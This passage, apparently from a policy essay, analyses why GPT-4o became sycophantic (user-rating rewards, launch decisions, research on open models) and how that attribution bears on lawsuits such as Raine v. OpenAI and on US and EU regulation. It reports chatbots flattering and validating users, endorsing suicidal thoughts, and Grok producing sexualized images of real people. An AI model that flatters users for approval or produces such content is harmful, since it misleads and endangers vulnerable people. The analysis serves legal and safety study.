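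An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.5 higher. Three changes each shift 7 percentage points of weight, in effect, from the primary signal to the ratings:

| | Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
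| Before the changes | 90% | 10% | −0.13 |
| Any one change | 83% | 17% | −0.08 |
| All three changes | 69% | 31% | +0.02 |

An engineer who tested each of the three changes alone would find that training still discouraged flattery. Together, the changes make training encourage it, even though users' tastes and the primary signal stay the same.

ChatGPT's mix of users can't explain the sudden increase in sycophancy, because it didn't change over a weekend. OpenAI said that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous but doesn't explain why it suddenly increased. User feedback contributed to the increase because ratings affected the training and because a small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, which persuaded OpenAI to launch it. That test didn't protect against sycophancy, since it would favor a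 flattering model if people enjoy flattery.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone intended the model to flatter users, and OpenAI had instructed models not to do so in its Model Spec. On this account, the flattery was a training artifact that arose partly through user feedback. OpenAI also appears to have been negligent, since it admitted that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", that it had no launch test for it, and that it released the update although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

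### What employees later told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rate had by then become an important measure at OpenAI, and a company spokesperson described it as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

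Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. One member said it felt off. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

This is hard to reconcile with the post-mortem, where OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never put it in a test report. The dates of the messages and who read them would matter a great deal, because if the people who approved the launch had read a specific warning about sycophancy, their decision would look reckless rather than negligent.

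OpenAI had other warnings. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Testing for sycophancy was clearly feasible, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

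None of this shows that OpenAI aimed at flattery. If flattery makes people return more often, a company that repeatedly launches whichever version has the most returning users will tend to select flattering models, even if nobody there wants them.

The evidence that OpenAI accepted sycophancy is stronger for the version it restored, which dated from late March and which employees called GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company said it was working on further fixes, but in the meantime it gave GG to hundreds of millions of people.

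User feedback may have made GG sycophantic too. People involved in the training said OpenAI had used millions of users' choices between pairs of answers to train updates to GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. They also said the company credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. If those choices did make GG sycophantic, the thumbs-up signal added to an influence users already had on the model.

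In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, then restored the old model for paying customers after they protested. In October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would remain available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI therefore can't plausibly deny that it knew of the harm by October. It later announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. By the end, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, and many of them were devoted to it, so comparing their problems with those of GPT-5's users would be a poor way to compare the models.

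### Why the findings on sycophancy seem to conflict

OpenAI's explanation appears to conflict with some of the research on open models, mostly because the groups studied different models and some were explaining a level of sycophancy while others were explaining a change in it.

| Source | Model or data | Level or change | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Three small open models | Mostly the level | Most of the sycophancy was present after SFT |
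| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 | Change during preference training | A rise from 12% to 32%, mainly because of the models that wrote the answers |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Three datasets of human choices | Neither, since they trained no model on the data | People slightly preferred agreement |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 14 finished models | Change after adding a user profile | An average rise of 6.97 points |
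| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Change from one version to the next | User ratings and other changes weakened a restraint |

OpenAI was explaining why HH was more sycophantic than GG, but did not explain why GG was sycophantic. GPT-4o could have learned much of GG's sycophancy from its SFT data, as the small open models seem to have done. Personalization is compatible with all of the training explanations, because a profile affects a model after training.

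Models also differ in when they become sycophantic. On the moral questions that Huang and Cai used, K2-Horizon already gave in to users at the first checkpoint tested. In Apertus, the effect of an opposing opinion stayed low through pre-training, then rose from 10 to 27 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 model lineages, the typical difference between the base and finished model was 11 points, an increase in some lineages and a decrease in others.

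The same answers can also have different effects depending on how a developer uses them. When Blank and colleagues used the preferred answers from OLMo 3's preference data as ordinary SFT examples, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it had in preference training. When they tried six other methods that learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, it rose at least as much as in the original preference training. Neither the data nor the training method alone fully explains the increase.

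The weak preference for agreement in human data is also compatible with OpenAI's account, because none of the three datasets included ratings collected in ChatGPT. In Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin in favor of agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among HH-RLHF's paid raters, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 over the same comparison. Real users may therefore reward agreement more than paid raters do in the conversations where it is most dangerous, although the two projects also gave people different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

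How often a model gives in to users is also distinct from which questions it gives in on. Huang and Cai found that even when a base model gave in often, its behavior poorly predicted which questions the finished model would give in on. Early training can therefore account for much of a model's overall sycophancy, while later training determines which questions trigger it.

Nobody has confirmed why the two estimates for OLMo 3's preference training, 3 points and 20 points, are so far apart. Both checkpoints are public, so a researcher could run both sets of challenges on them. OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, but the profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues added did increase it. Placing a profile directly before the question may have a stronger effect than ChatGPT's memory feature, but OpenAI hasn't published its own test. Nobody knows yet how much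 of the sycophancy in commercial models began with human raters.

### How far to trust a post-mortem

Only OpenAI could have compared how often its models mentioned goblins with and without the Nerdy personality, or known which rewards it had added when training GPT-4o. But it also chose what to publish and had a stake in the findings. It admitted that it had no test for sycophancy and overrode its testers, which is credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement that the flattery was unintended deserves more scrutiny because it helps the company.

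OpenAI's admission that it forgot a test is embarrassing but could still be convenient, since it sounds better than admitting it chose a model because it keeps people coming back. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests but didn't give HH's results. It said the restored version, GG, had "more balanced responses", which may be true compared with HH, but didn't mention that GG was sycophantic too.

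It also mentioned the system prompt only as part of the remedy. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If that message contributed to the flattery, then a written instruction was part of the cause, and the explanation based on rewards is incomplete.

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the update, called it an "early assessment", and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state more firmly that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. They don't describe an experiment that established this, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

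The harmless case also came with much better numbers. OpenAI gave percentages for mentions of goblins but no sycophancy rate for any version of GPT-4o, and xAI published no rates when it blamed three instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts. This may be partly because mentions of goblins are easy to count, while measuring sycophancy requires judging each reply. Companies also face less risk of a lawsuit over harmless behavior.

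To check OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, an outsider would need:

- GG, HH and the system prompts used with each, to measure both models on the same questions and to try HH with GG's prompt.
- Versions of the model trained with each combination of the changes. For the three that OpenAI named, that makes eight versions, including one with none of them and one with all three.
- The reward signals and their weights, to score pairs of flattering and honest replies.
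- The A/B results, the testers' messages and the launch decision, all with dates.

Outsiders can check a small part of the goblin account. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction suppressing goblins, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex can compare its answers with and without that instruction. If the model starts mentioning goblins again when the instruction is removed, the habit is in the model, but this doesn't show that the Nerdy reward caused it.

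Government investigators can demand much more. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. These records could show who had read the warnings about HH and how much its return rate influenced the decision to launch it. But they could show whether the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery only if OpenAI had trained a version without that reward and kept the results. If it hadn't, someone would have to train that version now to find out.

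## What each attribution changes in liability

People who sue over harm from a chatbot often don't have to prove why it behaved as it did. American plaintiffs can bring several legal claims at once, and each depends on different facts about the developer's conduct and state of mind. A finding that nobody intended a model to flatter its users may defeat one claim without affecting another. The rules vary by state, and many of the important cases so far are in California and Florida.

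### What the main claims require

A *design defect* claim is about the product. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT defective on several grounds: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have used a safer design. None of these grounds depends on intent, so two equally flattering models are equally defective even if one company made its model flattering on purpose and the other did so by accident.

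Research on the origins of a tendency helps most in deciding whether a safer design was possible. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that the usual tests fit a model's outputs poorly. An expert can point to the missing guard on a power saw, but a safer alternative to a model may require a different training run. Such an alternative can still be quite concrete, as when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on OLMo 3's preference pairs and nearly eliminated the sycophancy. A developer would probably reply that a safer model is worse at other things, which is roughly why OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o that it knew was too sycophantic.

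*Failure to warn* requires that the developer did not adequately warn of a risk it knew or could have known about. *Negligence* requires careless conduct, such as releasing a model without a test that a reasonable company would have run. Neither requires anyone to have wanted the harm.

Intent can still matter in a negligence case if the claim relies on another law that requires it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court may treat the violation of a safety law as negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion in which plaintiffs' lawyers say that four of eight California cases against OpenAI rely on this doctrine. The motion cites the state's criminal ban on aiding suicide, which applies only to people who do so deliberately. If a training accident caused a model to encourage suicide, the company's lack of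 intent would be a good defense to a claim based on that ban, but not to an ordinary negligence claim.

*Deceptive practices* claims concern what the company told the public. Florida's consumer protection law covers statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Carelessness can be enough, because a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

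*Fraud* is harder to prove. The speaker must generally have known that a statement was false, or not cared whether it was true, and the victim must have relied on it. Florida's fraud claim alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Proving only that OpenAI should have known would not normally be enough.

*Punitive damages* are extra money meant to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct, approved it or knowingly let it happen. A worried message between two researchers would not meet this standard unless it reached someone at that level.

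| Claim | Developer wanted or knew of the tendency | Training produced it unintended | Users contributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Not required, though records may show that a safer design was available | No defense | Defense if the use was unforeseeable; otherwise may reduce damages |
| Failure to warn | Shows that the company knew of the risk | Defense only if nobody could have known of the risk | Weak defense if the company could foresee such users |
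| Negligence | Helps the plaintiff a great deal | No defense if careful testing would have found it | May reduce damages |
| Deceptive practices | Helps to prove a willful violation | Little relevance | Little relevance |
| Fraud | Usually essential | Strong defense, unless the company learned of the tendency before making the statement | Defense if the user didn't rely on the statement |
| Punitive damages | Usually essential, though conscious disregard of a serious risk can be enough | Strong defense, unless senior staff knew of the danger and did nothing | Doesn't excuse conscious disregard |

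Showing that the developer did not intend the harmful behavior could help a plaintiff. American law also recognizes manufacturing defects, where a product differs from what its maker intended, and the maker is liable for these no matter how careful it was. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids sycophancy, so a lawyer could argue that a sycophantic ChatGPT departs from its intended design. Courts might well reject this argument, because a manufacturing defect usually affects a few units, while every copy of a model has the same weights. The Raine family and Florida both allege design defects instead.

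The date of the injury can matter as much as the cause of the behavior. Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users. If the model harmed someone the following month, "nobody intended it" would be a much weaker defense against punitive damages than if the harm had occurred in 2024, even if the flattery had the same origin in both cases.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defense

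Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with GPT-4o about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They first alleged that the company had rushed the model to market without adequate testing.

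Matthew and Maria Raine filed their *First Amended Complaint* in October 2025. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the complaint, says OpenAI "twice dismantled suicide prevention safeguards" to increase engagement. According to the family, OpenAI's rules originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The family says the company replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to keep talking and offer support, then removed the subject from the list of prohibited content in February 2025. The family's lawyers say the amendment changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) explains in TIME.

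The published rules may well show that OpenAI deliberately chose to keep such conversations going, but not that it did so to increase engagement, since some clinicians would advise against abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager. The family alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April. That timing fits their account, but a boy whose condition was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more under the old rules too. The family would also have to show that the new rules affected the model he was using.

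Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's November 2025 answer denied causing Adam's death, said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and pointed to risk factors he had described that dated from several years before he used ChatGPT. TechSpot quotes OpenAI's claim that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" contributed to the harm. OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide.

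These defenses all attribute at least part of the harm to the user, but legally they work in different ways.

Misuse is a full defense in California only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. That will be difficult to show when a company bans conversations about suicide in its terms and writes rules for how its model should handle them, because it has plainly foreseen them. The more than 100 referrals also count against OpenAI on this defense, because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected what kind of conversation it was in. They are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that its safeguards were reasonable.

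The claim that Adam broke the terms of service is an even weaker defense. A company generally can't use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injuries from a defective product, and minors in California can cancel most contracts. The breach is mainly useful as evidence that Adam was partly at fault.

Comparative fault reduces damages by the injured person's share of responsibility. If a jury sets damages at $10 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the developer pays $7 million. If it finds the user 60% at fault, the developer pays $4 million in California but usually nothing in Florida, which bars claims by people who are mostly responsible for their own injuries. A jury may be reluctant to assign much fault to a suicidal child.

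A prior illness doesn't prevent a claim, because defendants must take their victims as they find them. If ChatGPT made an existing condition worse, OpenAI could be liable for the worsening. The illness matters much more to causation, since OpenAI can argue that the death would have happened without ChatGPT. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem aware of this. Tech Justice Law (2026) stressed, when announcing a suit over the death of another boy, 15-year-old Mathias Habib, that he had no history of mental health problems.

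None of these defenses covers user feedback. If other users' thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o more flattering, that was not Adam Raine's fault, and OpenAI chose to train on those ratings. The mix of users is also a poor defense, because a company can foresee that some of its users will be in crisis.

Comparative fault is also less useful when the victim never used the chatbot. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

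The Raine case is now coordinated with other cases in San Francisco, a move OpenAI supported and the family opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve cases in February until a judge could take them over. Reports on the proceeding through mid-October 2026 mention no verdict.

### The other lawsuits

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it. This distinction probably favors plaintiffs who complain of sycophancy,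 because a tendency to agree with everybody is easier to describe as part of the design than a single bad answer is.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused the boy's death. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have also rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI's maker in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

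The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

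Coordinating the cases is a good way to address why the model behaved as it did. The plaintiffs say that their cases involve the same product "(and even version)", so the same training records and launch decisions could be used as evidence in all of them. Each family would still have to prove what the model did to the person in its own case.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

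Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It brought ten counts, including negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The newsletter post *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney) notes that Florida's consumer law allows this for officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, so knowledge matters more to the claim against Altman than to the one against the company. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal children's privacy law. Florida objected (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026), and by September 10 the judge had sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

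On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits came after an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved similar claims about social media.

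The origin of ChatGPT's behavior matters less for this claim. If OpenAI said that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and it wasn't, the statement misled parents regardless of whether the danger came from a reward signal, a system prompt or an unlucky training run. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

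### Sycophancy as alleged proof of intent

The complaints nonetheless treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI meant to manipulate people. Plaintiffs in the California motion list "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features they say were designed to create dependency. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

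Florida's complaint contains the fullest allegation of developer intent. It calls sycophancy a "feature", introduced in 2025, that OpenAI designed to draw people into longer conversations, which bring it training data and subscriptions. The evidence is mostly about ChatGPT's outputs. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also describes Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that he had made a great mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT told him to upgrade to a paid plan to develop his theory, and he did.

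These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT was sycophantic toward Brooks, but they do little to establish why. The ratio of "yes" to "no" doesn't even establish sycophancy by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions people ask. Sycophancy also appeared in several companies' models by 2023, and in open models whose developers earned nothing from longer conversations, so OpenAI probably didn't invent it as a feature in 2025.

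The commercial motive more plausibly explains OpenAI's launch decisions, such as releasing HH, the GPT-4o version that employees had found sycophantic. If the records confirm the employees' account, Florida could argue that OpenAI accepted the model's flattery, but not that it designed the model to flatter users.

Florida's complaint alleges both recklessness and willfulness, saying of ChatGPT's friend-like design that "at very best this design feature is reckless, and at worst it is willful". Plaintiffs often plead in the alternative like this, and they risk little by doing so, since most of their claims require neither. Proving intent can even hurt a plaintiff, because California doesn't let insurers cover losses from an insured company's own willful acts. A small developer found to have acted on purpose might therefore be unable to pay.

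### Laws that limit "the AI did it"

California bars one version of the training-artifact defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

A developer therefore can't escape liability by saying that its model learned to flatter on its own. It can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the flattery, or that the user would have been harmed anyway. These arguments may rest on the same facts about training, so the law changes less than it seems to. It mainly makes developers use those facts to support a recognized defense, rather than to present the model as an independent wrongdoer.

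The European Union has gone further with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

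Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
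2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely.

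The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Unless a member state has decided otherwise, it can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A company that never tested for sycophancy could hardly use this defense, since published tests have existed for years. Lack of intent is not a defense in Europe. If the injured person was also at fault, the court may reduce the damages.

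The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, along with damage to property and data. It would not compensate someone for a bad investment that a chatbot flattered them into, or for politically slanted answers. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault.

### Liability for systems without intentions

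Much of the law depends on what somebody intended, which makes it hard to apply when a machine does what a person used to do. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability required intent, companies could reduce their liability by replacing employees with software. The paper therefore proposes objective standards, under which courts could treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable results of what it does, or require the people who build and deploy it to take reasonable care.

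Under an objective standard, a court would not need to decide whether a flattering chatbot "wanted" to please anyone. It could still consider the developer's intentions, because OpenAI's managers have states of mind even if ChatGPT doesn't, and courts already have methods for establishing what people knew and intended. An objective standard is most useful when no employee knew about the behavior, as with a tendency that nobody had tested for.

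Scholars disagree about what the liability standard should be. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too weak because plaintiffs must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and often nobody knows how to make an advanced model safe. He would hold developers strictly liable for harms from dangerous systems and allow punitive damages even without malice or recklessness, to account for disasters too large to compensate.

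Bryan Choi takes nearly the opposite view in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). He prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems, while strict liability focuses on the technology. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposed judging the machine's conduct by a negligence standard when it takes over a person's job. He argued that strict liability would discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines.

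Each proposal has trouble with sycophancy. Choi's would give courts a reason to examine OpenAI's missing launch test, but someone harmed by a model that had passed every reasonable test would recover nothing. Abbott's requires a comparison, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot that comforts a desperate user should meet the standard of a therapist, a friend or another chatbot. Weil's strict liability avoids both problems, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is often the hardest part of these cases. Strict liability could also encourage companies to turn vulnerable people away.

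The case for strict liability is strongest when only the developer can investigate. Under a negligence rule, a developer may gain by not looking for problems, because records of what it found can later prove what it knew. Under strict liability, it has to pay whether or not it knew, so it has a better reason to look. Punitive damages are better suited to developers that found problems and ignored them.

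### Who pays when the cause is unknown

In an ordinary American lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, so most uncertainty counts against the plaintiff. That rule works badly for questions about why a model has a harmful tendency. Usually only the developer can retrain the model without a suspect reward or dataset, and if plaintiffs needed the result, the developer would have a strong reason not to run the experiment. It makes more sense for this uncertainty to count against the developer. Strict liability does this by making it unnecessary to prove why the model has the tendency, and the European directive does part of it through presumptions.

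It can also be uncertain whether the tendency harmed a particular person. Suppose that among a million vulnerable users, 10 a year would suffer a certain serious injury with an honest model, and 14 would with a flattering one. If flattery never prevents such an injury, the model caused 4 of the 14, but nobody may be able to tell which, so each victim has a 29% chance of being one of the 4. Without stronger evidence from their own chat logs, all 14 would lose under the usual more-likely-than-not standard, and the developer would pay for none of the harm. If the flattering model raised the number to 25, each victim's chance would be 60%, and all 25 could win, including the 10 whom the model didn't harm.

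Courts could instead award each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability that the model was responsible. In the first case, 14 people would each receive 29% of their losses, and the developer would pay for the equivalent of 4 injuries, the number it caused. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. But this method needs reliable injury rates for both models, which nobody has published for any commercial chatbot. It also gives the people the model did harm less than a third of what they lost.

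Until such figures exist, a court could reasonably shift the burden of proof in stages. The plaintiff would first have to show that the model had a dangerous tendency, that the tendency appeared in their own conversations, and that it could be expected to cause this kind of injury. The developer would then have to show that the injury would probably have happened anyway. In the Raine case, OpenAI would have to prove its claim about Adam's earlier risk factors, rather than his parents having to disprove it. OpenAI might succeed, since a long history of suicidal thoughts is serious evidence.

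## What each attribution changes in regulation

Courts mostly deal with harm that particular people have already suffered, while a regulator can make a company change a model for everyone. The wording of the rule determines whether the regulator must first find out why the model misbehaves, because some rules prohibit developers from having certain aims and others prohibit products from having certain effects.

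### The American order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, applies to the language models that US federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). A slanted answer therefore breaches this rule only if the developer put the slant there on purpose. The order also requires models to be truthful, and that requirement doesn't mention intent, so a false answer can breach it whatever the cause.

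One of the order's examples, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, is hard to classify. The order attributes this to training that put diversity before accuracy. Google said in 2024 that it had tuned its Gemini model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. If that account is right, Google intended the variety, but the inaccurate Vikings were a training artifact.

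In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased outputs, and a summary card for the model, system or data. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

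Not having the weights matters little for judging intent, since weights don't record anyone's motives. A system prompt is much better evidence, and bias test results can show that the vendor knew of a slant, though not where it came from. The biggest gap is in training records. The memo doesn't specifically ask for rater guidelines or reward definitions, so a vendor could use them to train a slant into the model and still hand over a neutral system prompt.

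Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and sets no minimum level of detail. The model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Grok was still in wide federal use in March 2026, although a coalition that included Hickok's organization had warned that buying it violated the order.

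Agencies can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the vendor then pays the decommissioning costs. The origin of a slant therefore matters less, because a vendor that leaves it uncorrected after an agency points it out has accepted it.

But the order lets vendors comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example in a published system prompt. xAI published the July 2025 instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so the company could argue that users were able to see it. The encoding rule therefore applies mainly to partisanship that vendors hide.

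### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation with the same objective or effect.

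The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, even though the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act seems to require intent. This can happen, for instance, when people give manipulative responses good ratings during training, which is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy.

Suppose a chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication, and they become seriously ill. Because the rule covers effects, the authority would not have to prove that the developer wanted the model to flatter people. It would have to prove that the flattery was a manipulative or deceptive technique and that the person would have decided differently without it. Causation may be just as hard to prove as motive. The developer's ability to blame its users would be limited, because the Act's preamble makes allowance for outside factors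 only if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen them.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would undress real people in photographs, including children, when asked. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualized images of children.

X initially blamed users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) cites a January 8 Irish Examiner report that Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also held users responsible rather than X, breaking with his government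 colleagues.

The users who requested these images knew what they were asking for, and punishing them is reasonable. But Grok could have refused. X first limited image requests to paying subscribers, then announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The company could evidently restrict the behavior by changing Grok, even with the same users.

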